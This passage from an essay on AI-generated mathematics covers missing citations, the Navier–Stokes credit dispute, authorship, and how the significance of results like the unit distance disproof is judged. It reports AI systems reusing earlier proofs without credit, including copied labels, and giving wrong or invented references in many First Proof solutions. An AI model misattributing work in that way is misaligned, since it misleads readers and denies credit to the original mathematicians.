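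The argument is simplest when the centres of the balls form a regular grid, with one ball for every volume *V* of space. The classical Poisson summation formula equates the sum of *f* over the grid points with 1/*V* times the sum of *f̂* over a related grid. The first sum is at most *f*(0), because every other grid point is at least 2 away from the origin. The second sum is at least *f̂*(0), because none of its terms is negative. So 1/*V*, the number of balls per unit of volume, is at most *f*(0)/*f̂*(0). The same bound holds for irregular packings.

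The hard part is finding a function that makes this ratio small, because *f* and *f̂* have to satisfy their conditions at the same time. The Mellin transform helps with this. It turns *f*, as a function of the distance *r*, into a function of a new variable *s*:

M*f*(*s*) = ∫₀^∞ *f*(*r*) *r*^(*s*−1) d*r*.

In *n* dimensions, M*f̂*(*s*) equals an explicit factor times M*f*(*n* − *s*), so a question about two functions becomes a question about one.

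OpenAI's paper presented the use of the Mellin transform here as a new idea. Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, recognized it from Section 5 of a paper he and a collaborator posted in 2016, which OpenAI did not cite. In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, Miller (2026) reports that a Google search for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" returned the 2016 paper as its first hit. An hour later, OpenAI's post ranked above it.

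Miller does not dispute that the theorem is new, and he is "deeply impressed" that it beats the Kabatiansky–Levenshtein bound, which dates from 1978. He argues that OpenAI must have trained its models on the 2016 paper and asks what else could explain the similarity. A capable system might well have tried the Mellin transform independently, since it is a standard tool for functions that depend only on distance. That would make the lapse less serious, but OpenAI would still have owed Miller a citation, because anyone who presents a step as new should first look for earlier uses of it.

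The group theorists' complaint concerned non-sofic groups. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if shuffles of a finite set can imitate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. For a tolerance of 1%, this means that each element in the part can be assigned a shuffle of the same finite set so that combining shuffles matches combining elements for at least 99% of the points, and the shuffle for every element other than the identity moves at least 99% of them. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, and OpenAI's paper proved that some group is not.

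Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at the University of Cambridge, was stunned until he examined the paper as he would a human author's. The theorem was new, but he and his colleagues found that the key step of its proof combined ideas from two earlier papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

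Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that OpenAI's first announcement described the problems as having "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Most readers would take this to mean that work on soficity had been stuck, when important ideas for the solution had appeared in the previous ten years. The statement may still be literally true of soficity, if nobody had come closer to exhibiting a non-sofic group. OpenAI later changed the announcement, which now describes each result as resolving or making substantial progress on "a long-standing open problem" and no longer mentions a lack of earlier progress.

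Scientific American presents both cases as failures to cite earlier work properly, but Fournier-Facio blames OpenAI's publicity and thinks the company's mathematicians did their best to attribute the ideas correctly in the paper. Miller's complaint is about the paper itself.

### Why citations make no difference to the kernel

Lean code can include a citation as a comment:

```
/-- The idea for this step comes from a 2016 paper. -/
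theorem four : 2 + 2 = 4 := by decide
```

Lean's kernel receives the same statement and proof term with or without the comment in the first line that cites Miller's paper. It would therefore accept the sphere-packing theorem in OpenAI's files even if the comment were missing, named the wrong paper, or credited the idea to somebody else.

Formalization removes one of the usual reasons for citing. In an ordinary paper, a reference often stands in for a proof, so an author who borrows a difficult lemma without citing it leaves a gap that a referee will probably notice. A Lean proof has no such gaps, because every lemma is either proved there or imported from a library. Leaving out the source therefore doesn't make the proof any less correct, and no missing step prompts the reader to ask where the idea came from.

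The list of library theorems that a proof uses is only a partial guide to its sources, because it shows logical dependence, not where the ideas came from. If an AI system takes a method from a 2016 paper and proves each step itself, the paper will not appear in the list. If the proof uses a Mathlib theorem, the list will include that theorem, but the people named at the top of a Mathlib file formalized the results in it and often did not discover them.

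### Misconduct or ordinary omission

In OpenAI's defence, human mathematicians leave out relevant papers too. They usually post a preprint first, partly so that colleagues can point out what is missing, and then add the references in the next version. OpenAI's release ran to nearly 250 pages across many fields, and people would not normally accuse a human author of misconduct over one or two omissions in a document that long. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company was "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians" and planned small updates to the paper that week.

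The evidence of intent is also weak. US federal rules count plagiarism as research misconduct only if somebody commits it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and they exclude honest error. Miller told Scientific American that OpenAI was disregarding earlier work "in a deliberate way". But in his own note he considers both carelessness and an inability to find the right citations, and says he would like to think it was the second. He also writes that he stopped looking after barely getting through the second page, so his view that the problem is systematic goes well beyond what he had checked.

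However, ordinary correction depends on being able to reach the author. Miller could not find a contact address for the paper, tried other routes, and on August 16 wrote that he had still received no reply. The mistake in the announcement also exaggerated OpenAI's achievement. By the time the company changed the wording, news of the results had already reached a larger audience than a mathematician's preprint usually does.

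The missing citation was probably a careless omission of a familiar kind. The claim about a decade without progress seems a more serious failure, because a company publicizing ten results should have asked specialists before making it. In its announcement, OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of the proofs, which Lean had already checked, but makes no similar promise about the citations.

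### What First Proof's referees found

Two complaints about ten results can't show how often AI systems leave out credit. First Proof is a better source. In this project, mathematicians test AI systems on research problems that the mathematicians have solved but not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of four systems on ten problems, which produced 39 solutions written in ordinary mathematical language. Two or three expert referees judged each solution without knowing which system had written it.

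Problem 2 came from Richard Schwartz of Brown University. It is a variant of an old question about Möbius bands, the loops made by giving a strip of paper a half-twist and joining its ends. In a 2025 paper, Schwartz proved that the strip's length must be more than √3 times its width. For First Proof, he replaced the smooth paper with a surface made of triangles, and let each triangle's boundary edge shrink while its other two edges stretch. The task was to prove that √3 is still the threshold.

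The published theorem does not cover this version, so a solution would be new, but the main idea of its proof carries over. That idea is to find two line segments across the strip whose images in space lie in one plane, are perpendicular and do not cross, like the strokes of a T, and then compare lengths. Before the test, Schwartz wrote that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly. Somebody who didn't know it might need years, and he had worked on the original question on and off for about four.

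Three of the systems solved the problem, all by adapting his published proof:

| System | Treatment of Schwartz's paper | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zürich and others) | Followed it line by line in places, including its labels, without citing it | Minor revisions |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | Followed its argument and cited two older authors, but not Schwartz | Minor revisions |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | Followed its argument but cited it only as background to another part of the proof | Minor revisions |
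| Momus (Princeton) | Cited its theorem, which does not apply to the new version | Reject |

The ProofCouncil solution reused Schwartz's terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and his labels B, T, D and H without credit. This is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared technique would be, because another author would have had no reason to choose the same four letters. Abouzaid and colleagues write that such a paper from a human author would probably have been rejected immediately. Yet the second half of the solution contained an original construction from six triangles that surprised and impressed the referees.

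The solutions passed because the editors had told referees that a correct and comprehensible solution should never rank below "minor revisions", however bad its citations. That rule makes sense for a test of whether AI systems can prove things. But it means the headline result, that at least one system solved seven of the ten problems, does not show whether the solutions gave proper credit. The report distinguishes minor revisions for citations alone from those for mathematical errors.

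Across the whole test, the referees flagged citation problems in 23 of the 39 solutions. Fifteen omitted a relevant work, 12 had a reference that was wrong, irrelevant or invented, and four of these had both faults. The count includes solutions that the referees rejected, and it may be too low, since referees can only notice that a paper is missing if they know of it. Still, it suggests that poor attribution is common in AI-written mathematics.

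OpenAI asked in its prompt for careful citations and the scholarship customary in the mathematical literature, but referees found citation problems in eight of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten solutions. The university teams had built systems meant to check citations, but these still often failed.

Credit was harder to judge for Problem 1, in the theory of computation. Two solutions used arguments similar to those in a paper by Dan Turetsky but did not cite him. A referee called this "a serious and very concerning oversight" if the AI system had known of Turetsky's work, and thought it likely that the system had. Unlike in Schwartz's case, the solutions contained no labels that showed whether it did.

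### Subconscious plagiarism

In their study of 700 Erdős problems, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which an AI system reproduces knowledge from its training data without attribution. The word "subconscious" is a metaphor. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a language model to predict text, and the model may become able to reproduce an argument without keeping a record of its source. Even a system instructed to cite every source could therefore leave one out.

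When an AI's proof resembles an older one, there are three main explanations:

- the system looked up the older proof while working on the problem
- it had learned the proof, or something derived from it, in training
- it arrived at the same argument independently

Researchers can usually tell from the logs whether the system looked something up. Feng and colleagues searched the reasoning records of their agent, Aletheia, and concluded that it had not taken its rediscovered solutions directly from the published ones. But they acknowledge that it could have learned them in training, perhaps through an intermediate source.

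It is harder to tell whether a model learned an idea in training or found it independently. Dates help only if the published proof appeared too late to be in the training data, in which case independent discovery is the natural explanation. For an older source, such as Miller's paper, both explanations remain possible. In principle, a developer could train a second model without the paper and see whether it still finds the idea, but this would be extremely expensive for a large model, and the training data would also have to exclude every other text that repeats the idea.

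Feng and colleagues point out that formal verification cannot help with this problem. But the duty to credit does not depend on solving it. A mathematician who rediscovers a known method and then learns of the earlier paper is expected to cite it, and the same rule works for AI. The system's history does affect blame and how much originality to attribute to the system.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

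These questions become harder when the earlier work is unpublished, as in the dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been studying whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, meaning that speeds grow without limit in a finite time. They announced a breakdown for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, when an outside force acts on the fluid. About 12 hours later, according to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI announced a result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity. Its proof also uses an outside force.

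Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and then used the method they were using. The two sides' accounts differ on several points:

| Point | Buckmaster | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Why the company took up the problem | It had heard about the pair's progress | It heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and wanted to test a new model |
| Source of the method | The company adopted the pair's approach | Nobody at OpenAI saw the pair's work before its release or used it in prompts |
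| Drafts the pair had entered into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | They might have played a role | Nobody accessed specific user data for the project |
| Credit for Alpöge | Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI pushed to leave Alpöge out as an author because of the job at Anthropic | Bubeck denies trying to take away Alpöge's credit |

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports Buckmaster's concerns about Codex and about Alpöge's authorship. The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck, on X on September 8, gave his own version of the private talks and apologized for one remark. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed Bubeck.

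OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's fullest account. OpenAI heard the rumours on September 1 and set groups of AI agents to work on every open Millennium problem. Some groups received the Navier–Stokes problem with an outside force, and others received the version without one. About 100 agents first found a breakdown for the Euler equations without a force, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The successful group, of about 10,000 agents, finished on September 5, and the Lean check took another 17 hours. The company says it then contacted the pair to offer a joint announcement because it believed that they too had solved Navier–Stokes. It recognizes their priority on the forced Euler problem.

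If this account is accurate, OpenAI did not need a tip about the method, because it had tried all the versions. The two efforts could also be similar without any leak, because both teams could read the published work in which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the approach through an outside force. In a press briefing, Bubeck said the model had solved the Euler problem by completely different means from Buckmaster and Alpöge's. But *Scientific American*'s *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs. Altman's remark that "the approaches appear to be different" therefore holds better for Euler than for Navier–Stokes.

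However, the timing is a reason to ask for more evidence. In *A Modest Proposal*, Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, traces the public rumour to September 4, three days after OpenAI says it heard. The company could have heard it privately, which would fit its account but leave open how much the rumour revealed. Even a bare report that somebody has solved a problem is useful, since it suggests the problem is within reach. Woit argues that people should ask companies exactly how they obtained such results, as well as whether the proofs are correct.

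OpenAI's most important concession is that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" helped improve its models, though it calls this unlikely. If this happened, it would be subconscious plagiarism from an unpublished source. A literature search could not detect it, and the authors might be the only outsiders able to recognize their idea. Nothing public shows that it happened, and OpenAI's statement that the proofs differ significantly counts against it. But outsiders cannot test OpenAI's account without its training data and logs.

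Whatever happened between the two teams, OpenAI's solution clearly drew on earlier work. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the solution closely follows a strategy suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. OpenAI's technical paper cites their work, but its public announcement, which far more people read, names none of the three. The announcement of the non-sofic groups result also left out credit that the technical paper gave.

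### Who signs the paper

The European Mathematical Society also points out that the Navier–Stokes paper lists OpenAI as its author, although the paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked together. It is unusual for a mathematics paper to name a company as its author. OpenAI had given its reasons a month earlier, with the "Ten advances". It argued that if an AI system generated a whole proof, claiming human authorship would misrepresent both the system's contribution and the nature of human intellectual work.

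If nobody at the company had the key idea, then putting an employee's name on the paper would mislead readers about the employee and about the AI system. But authorship also identifies somebody who will answer for the paper. Feng and colleagues argue that papers should always have human writers, even when the mathematics is entirely the AI's, because only people can be accountable for errors and wrong attributions.

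The most widely supported statement of this view is the *Leiden Declaration*, which a group of mathematicians, computer scientists and scholars of other fields published on June 2, 2026. Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues (2026), in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, write that credit and responsibility belong to humans and "should not be given to automated systems". The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed. Its recommendations cover all three duties of attribution:

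- Human authors remain responsible for complete and accurate citations, whatever tools they use.
- Because AI tools are known to attribute ideas poorly, authors must actively search for the sources that made a result possible, and say so in the paper if they cannot identify them.
- Papers should include a section disclosing the tools and computing resources used.

OpenAI's position is closer to the Declaration's than it first appears. OpenAI wants readers to know that a machine produced the argument, and a disclosure section can tell them. The Declaration calls for people to answer for the paper, and named employees could do that without claiming to have found the proof. A paper could therefore list the people responsible, describe the AI's part, and credit the mathematicians whose ideas the AI used. A paper signed only "OpenAI" names a legally responsible party, but someone like Miller wouldn't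 know from it whom to write to.

The main disagreement is about credit for the discovery itself. If nobody at the company had the idea, and an AI system cannot receive credit, then perhaps no living person should get it. The Leiden Declaration gives a partial answer when it states that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result". On this view, much of the credit goes to the people who did the earlier work.

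Mathematicians normally cite only the works they use directly. If a proof relies on a 2026 theorem that relied on a 1980 one, the author usually cites only the 2026 theorem. profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, objects that human authors will therefore fade from view as AI-written proofs multiply, even if every AI system cites perfectly. This has always happened to old results (few papers that use calculus cite Newton, for example), but it may happen much faster when AI systems produce the intermediate theorems within months. The Declaration asks for credit to the sources that "made a new result possible", which could mean more than direct citation, but it gives no rule for how far back an author should go.

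### The Clay prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of its Millennium Prize Problems, so credit for the Riemann hypothesis could bring a large award. The Institute has not yet awarded that prize, and OpenAI has said that it does not intend to claim the one for Navier–Stokes. The Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on December 4, calls the announcement of November 20 a moment of "enormous historic significance" and says that the Institute's unhurried way of evaluating results remains valuable.

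The Institute's rules cover how to evaluate a solution and how to assign credit. They were written when computers played a much smaller part in mathematics, but the Institute still stands by their principles of correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. Lean has provided very strong evidence that the proof is correct, but the kernels that accepted it cannot help the Institute decide how much of the credit should go to Alpöge, to the people at Anthropic who built Claude, or to earlier mathematicians whose ideas Claude may have used.

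The form of the proof makes that last group hard to identify. Alpöge posted only formal code, as TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports, and nobody can tell whose methods an argument uses without understanding it. Credit can't be assigned fairly until there is a readable explanation.

The Institute's only previous award led to a dispute over credit, even though the proof had human authors and specialists had understood it. In 2010, Grigori Perelman turned down the prize for the Poincaré conjecture, partly because he thought Richard Hamilton, whose method he had completed, had contributed at least as much as he had.

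## Whether a result matters

A result can pass all the tests described so far without mattering. The equation 48,271 × 90,533 = 4,370,118,443 is true, and Lean can prove it in a moment. A formal version would be faithful, and there is no earlier author to credit. The equation may well be new, since there are about four billion products of two five-digit numbers and nobody has had a reason to write most of them down. But it is of no interest, and a short program could generate many more theorems like it that the kernel would accept.

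A proof checker can reject invalid proofs, but it cannot pick out the theorems worth reading. In principle, a computer could list all Lean proof terms in order of length and keep the ones the kernel accepts. Every theorem with a proof in Lean would eventually appear, including Fermat's Last Theorem, but someone would still have to find it among a great deal of routine arithmetic. The list would resemble the library in a Jorge Luis Borges story, which holds every possible book and whose readers almost never find one that makes sense. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, used the image in the title of a February 2026 essay, *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*.

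### Seriousness, depth and taste

In a 1940 essay, the English mathematician G. H. Hardy tried to describe what makes a theorem worth reading. He called the best theorems "serious" and thought their seriousness lay in the significance of the ideas they connect, since most have no practical use. To him, a significant idea has natural links to many other mathematical ideas. He thought such an idea needs generality and depth, but admitted that he could define neither precisely.

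Hardy's example of a theorem without generality is that 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers that are whole multiples of their own reversals (8712 = 4 × 2178 and 9801 = 9 × 1089). He thought this suited a puzzle column. The proof is a tedious check of cases, and the fact leads to no further mathematics. By contrast, the ancient proof that √2 is irrational also works, with small changes, for √3, √5 and many other roots, and the discovery forced Greek mathematicians to rebuild their theory of proportion.

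Depth is harder to define. Hardy pictured mathematical ideas in layers, with the deeper ones underneath. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes needs no idea deeper than divisibility, so Hardy considered the theorem very important but not deep. Finding how quickly the primes thin out takes much more powerful tools from a lower layer. Depth also differs from difficulty, because a superficial fact can be very hard to prove.

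*What is good mathematics?* (Tao, 2007) lists 21 qualities, including solving a major problem, building a theory, finding a new technique, explaining well, elegance and rigour, and ends the list with "etc., etc." Tao notes that most of these qualities are partly subjective, but that rigour is an exception. A proof checker therefore covers only rigour, a quality on which people can expect to agree.

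The other entries often conflict, and Tao sees no obvious way to rank them. He imagines one field that solves unrelated problems by improvised methods, and another that keeps recasting old results in grander frameworks without any breakthrough. Each field pursues something good but risks decline. Which quality matters most depends on what a field lacks at the time. The first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis scores as high as possible for problem-solving, but its 17 million lines put it about as low as possible on Hardy's test of beauty, which requires economy and counts long lists of cases against a proof.

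A theorem and its proof can also differ in value. Tao's main example is Szemerédi's theorem, which guarantees long evenly spaced sequences in any set that contains a positive share of the whole numbers. Few people could easily follow Szemerédi's proof, but one of its lemmas, about approximating huge graphs by simple ones, became a standard tool far beyond the original problem. Someone who read only the formal statement of the theorem would have missed much of the work's value.

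### From minor problems to problem 1196

The first Erdős problems that AI systems solved rank low on almost any of these scales. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a paper about a new benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) write that many of these problems were obscure, forgotten until the website made them popular, and had solutions that slightly modified well-known techniques. Problem 728, the best-known case with no earlier solution, fits this description. Such results may still have some use. Quanta Magazine quotes a blog post in which Bloom, who runs the catalogue, wondered whether modern methods could clear up many of the obscure questions, leaving a core of interesting, difficult ones.

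Problem 1196 was the first to divide opinion. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as the primes. Erdős gave each number *a* a score of 1/(*a* log *a*) and showed that the total score of a primitive set cannot exceed a fixed bound. In 1966 he, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that the largest possible total approaches 1 as the smallest member of the set grows. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University had lowered the bound on this limit to about 1.399. In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt and got a proof.

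Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, rework the idea as a random walk. At each step, the walk divides the current number *n* by one of its prime-power divisors, choosing each power of a prime *p* with probability log *p*/log *n*. From 12 it goes to 6 or to 3 with probability 28% each (dividing by 2 or by 4), and to 4 with probability 44% (dividing by 3). Each number on the walk divides the one before, so the walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set, and its chances of visiting the different members add up to at most 1. If the chance of visiting each member *a* were at least 1/(*a* log *a*), the total score could not exceed 1. The proof constructs random chains based on this walk whose chances fall short of that bound only by a factor that tends to 1 as the numbers grow.

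Earlier work had in effect used a walk that always divides out the largest prime. Tao said in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* that people had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". He thought the problem might have been easier than expected, and that "the jury is still out on the long-term significance". In Castelvecchi (2026), *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, Litt called the result "reasonably interesting", unlike AI's earlier solutions to Erdős problems.

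Tao made his remark before he and seven co-authors published further uses of the method. In that paper, Alexeev and colleagues use it to prove a second 1966 conjecture, number 1217, on long chains of numbers that divide one another. They also give a shorter proof that the primes have the highest score of any primitive set, which Lichtman had proved in 2022. Finally, they settle a corrected form of the Banks–Martin conjecture, which specialists regarded as a master theorem for the area. By Hardy's standard of generality, these results are good evidence that the idea matters. But they are all in the theory of primitive sets, and Lichtman was already working on several of them. The best sign of wider importance would be a use of the walk on a question unrelated to primitive sets.

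### The unit distance problem

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced a much more important result. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid, the circle of radius 5 around a grid point passes through 12 others, because 25 = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4², so shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 gives each point up to 12 neighbours at distance 1. Using larger circles that pass through more grid points makes the number of pairs grow slightly faster than *n*. Erdős believed that, for any fixed positive *ε*, no arrangement could reach *n*^(1 + *ε*) pairs once *n* was large enough. An internal OpenAI model proved that, for some fixed positive *ε*, arrangements with that many pairs exist for arbitrarily large *n*.

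Alon, Bloom and colleagues give a shortened version of the proof, and their reactions to it, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). The points of a square grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, the numbers *a* + *bi* with whole *a* and *b*. The AI replaced these with the integers of other number systems, and made the system more complex as the number of points grew. The towers of number fields that make this work had been in the literature for decades, and coding theorists had used them, but nobody had successfully applied them to this problem.

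Noga Alon writes that probably every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the question. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, writes that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* and he had been asked for a quick opinion, he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation. He adds that no earlier AI proof had come close. Gowers says he lacks the background in algebraic number theory for a detailed assessment, so his verdict mainly reflects the problem's standing and the reactions of colleagues who could follow the argument.

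Bloom is more reserved. He asks whether an AI proof has taught mathematicians something new about the subject, and for this one his answer is "a moderated yes". The construction shows that number theory has far more to contribute to this kind of geometry than people suspected. But a proof that Erdős was right would probably have needed powerful new geometric tools, and the counterexample supplied none. Gowers at first misheard the news and spent an evening believing that the AI had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn it was a disproof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

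The papers that followed support the higher estimate. The exponent in the shortened proof exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Within days, Will Sawin raised it to more than 1.013 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). The best known upper bound is 4/3. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) addressed the same exponent in June. Both papers refine the original result, and refinements alone would be weak evidence, since someone is likely to try to improve any new bound.

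The applications to other problems matter more. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove the sum-product conjecture for real numbers, leaving the version for whole numbers open. The conjecture, another well-known question of Erdős, is that any finite set of numbers has either very many sums of pairs or very many products of pairs. In July *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) used number fields to improve an exponent from 4/5 to 2/3, the best possible value, and credited the decisive idea entirely to GPT-5.6 Pro. By then an AI system had both produced the original construction and helped to extend it.

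### Proxies for significance

These assessments take experts' time, and AI systems now produce far more results than experts can read. A natural shortcut is to measure something that usually accompanies significance.

The age of an open problem is the simplest proxy for how much its solution matters. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, had an AI model go through all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between March 1 and August 20, 2026. Among the papers whose authors disclosed substantial help from AI, it recorded 717 named open problems and labelled 510 of them fully resolved. It found dates for only 329 of the 717, of which 92 were from before 2000 and 36 were from 2026.

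These labels rest on what authors wrote about their own work, and Jin and colleagues warn that they do not mark verified solutions. Their list of the oldest resolved problems shows why the warning is needed. It begins with the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, dated 1913, when Ramanujan posed it, although Trygve Nagell proved it in 1948. It also includes the conjecture on primitive sets that Lichtman settled in 2022, where AI only helped to find a shorter proof. Even with correct dates, a problem's age would not show whether several generations had tried and failed to solve it or nobody had looked at it for sixty years.

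We should be able to tell those two apart by how much attention a problem has received, which *OEIS Open* tries to measure for 492 conjectures from the encyclopedia of integer sequences. For 47% of them, the sequence's entry lists no links or references. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37%. Sun conjectured that only 1, 4 and 6 can be written in exactly one way as a sum of two terms, each of which counts the primes up to a number of a particular form. For $41, one of Anthropic's Claude models found that 51,156 can too, and proved it in Lean. Hardy would probably have considered this result a puzzle rather than serious mathematics.

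These figures don't justify dismissing the whole set. A missing reference shows only that the entry lists none, and a reference to a sequence may have nothing to do with the conjecture about it. A prolific proposer can also have good taste, as Erdős did. The main weakness of attention as a proxy is that it records what people have already noticed, and GPT-5.4 Pro's method had no citations on the day the model produced its walk.

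A third measure is the prize money Erdős offered for some of his problems. For a proof or disproof in the unit distance problem, he offered $300 in 1982 and $500 in 1995. These sums are informative because he set them before anyone knew the answer. But they depend on difficulty as well as importance, they reflect one man's taste, and he offered no money for many good problems.

The cost of a solution might seem a more objective measure, now that companies charge for AI by the amount of text it processes. The figures for five results, all checked in Lean, suggest otherwise:

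| Problem | Benchmark | Result | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Bala's 2023 conjecture on remainders of a ratio of factorials | *OEIS Open* | Proved | $130 |
| A 2025 bound on the sum of the remainders of 1², 2², …, *n*² on division by *n* | *OEIS Open* | Proved | $86 |
| Erdős problem 74, on graphs that are almost two-colourable | *FrontierMath Erdős* | Disproved | $47 to $271 |
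| Erdős problem 126, on prime factors of sums | *FrontierMath Erdős* | Proved | $154 to $249 |
| Erdős problem 1, on sets whose subsets all have different sums | *FrontierMath Erdős* | Disproved | $405 and $1,384 |

Different models solved the two groups of problems, so the costs are only roughly comparable. Even so, the cheapest solution of problem 74, which Bloom had picked as one of the most interesting open Erdős problems, cost about a third as much as the congruence for factorials. Costs also varied almost sixfold between attempts on the same problem.

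Gowers and his colleagues have a subtler measure of difficulty, which is how long a list of hints an expert would need to reconstruct a proof. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. That hint is only one bit long, but it was valuable because almost everybody expected a proof. Another would be to try a sequence of ever larger number fields. Gowers guesses that the whole list is fairly short, and that the list for the celebrated 2010s solution of the related distinct distances problem would be much longer. If he is right, a result can deserve a place in a top journal even if its list of hints is short. The measure gives some indication of how impressive a discovery was, but much less of what mathematicians can do with it.

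### Choosing the problems in advance

*FrontierMath Erdős* relies on Bloom's judgement instead of proxies. He chose 68 conjectures, covering 65 of the 652 problems that were open on his site in August 2026. A human solution to each problem had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal. Adamczewski and Bloom call this "a very personal and subjective judgement", and note that seven of the problems concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which all sums of pairs are different), a favourite topic of Bloom's.

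The advantage of this method is that Bloom committed himself before any of the answers existed. Once a problem is solved, people are tempted to decide that it was easy all along, while a company announcing a solution is tempted to present it as hard. Five AI models then had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. With further attempts and more than $220,000 of computing, the same model solved five.

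One of the five was problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931 at the age of 18. Different subsets of the powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) always have different sums. Erdős asked whether the largest number in any set of *n* numbers with this property must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The AI proved that the largest number can be smaller than any such fraction.

Choosing problems in advance also has a limit, because Bloom could judge only the questions. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. Lean has verified the five proofs, but Adamczewski and Bloom describe the informal accounts as placeholders until experts prepare proper papers. Their scoring also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a famous unsolved problem, which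 mathematicians often regard as a final result on that conjecture.

The benchmark also supplies every question, so an AI system would get no credit for posing a fruitful new one. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Litt, who finds that in his own research "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them".

### Use, fame and AI judges

Later use can help show whether a result matters, but it doesn't remove the need for judgment. The strongest evidence that problem 1196 and the unit distance result matter is what people did with them afterwards, and Tao thinks many mathematical qualities are hard to measure except with hindsight. Hardy argued, however, that a theorem's consequences are only the evidence of its seriousness, and some uses are no evidence of it. For example, the equation at the start of this section gives the two prime factors of 4,370,118,443,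 and some encryption systems depend on keeping such factors secret. If someone had built a key from that number, the equation would be very useful to a thief, but mathematicians would still have no interest in it.

Counting how often a result is used can't replace judgment about whether it matters, because someone still has to judge how much each use matters. Counts also become less reliable as papers get easier to write, since an AI system could write a hundred papers that build on one dull theorem. In the survey by Jin and colleagues, the share of mathematics papers disclosing substantial AI help rose from 1.4% in March to 14.1% in August. Uses also take time to accumulate, which doesn't help an editor or a student who has to decide this month what to read.

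A second reply is that a famous problem is already known to matter. This works well for the Riemann hypothesis. A reader who knows nothing about zeta functions can rely on more than a century of mathematicians' interest in the statement, and can use Comparator to confirm that the proved statement is the one in Mathlib. But the reader is still relying on earlier human judgments, and those judgments are more about the question than the answer. Gowers and Bloom both thought a proof in the unit distance problem would have been worth more than a counterexample, although the problem was equally famous either way. Fame also can't show whether most theorems matter, because the questions they answer were never well known.

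The third possibility is to have AI systems judge significance as experts do. This has been tried once, by accident, when Google's Gemini picked the conjectures now in *OEIS Open*. It was told to choose ones that were "non-trivial, mathematically interesting, not famous open problems" and suitable for automated proof. The benchmark's author, Tom Adamczewski, nevertheless describes their significance as uncertain. This is weak evidence against AI judges, because the instructions excluded famous problems, whose interest is best established, and nobody asked experts to make the same selection for comparison.

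Current systems may well be better at this. A fair test would have them predict which of this year's theorems mathematicians will be using in five years, and compare their predictions with those of human experts. But even if a system beat the experts, its judgments would not be like a proof checker's. Correct kernels must agree on whether a proof is valid, while excellent mathematicians can disagree about whether a theorem matters because one values new techniques and another values solved problems. An AI judge would have to choose between such priorities, and a reader who did not share its choice could reasonably reject its verdict.

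## Whether anyone understands the proof

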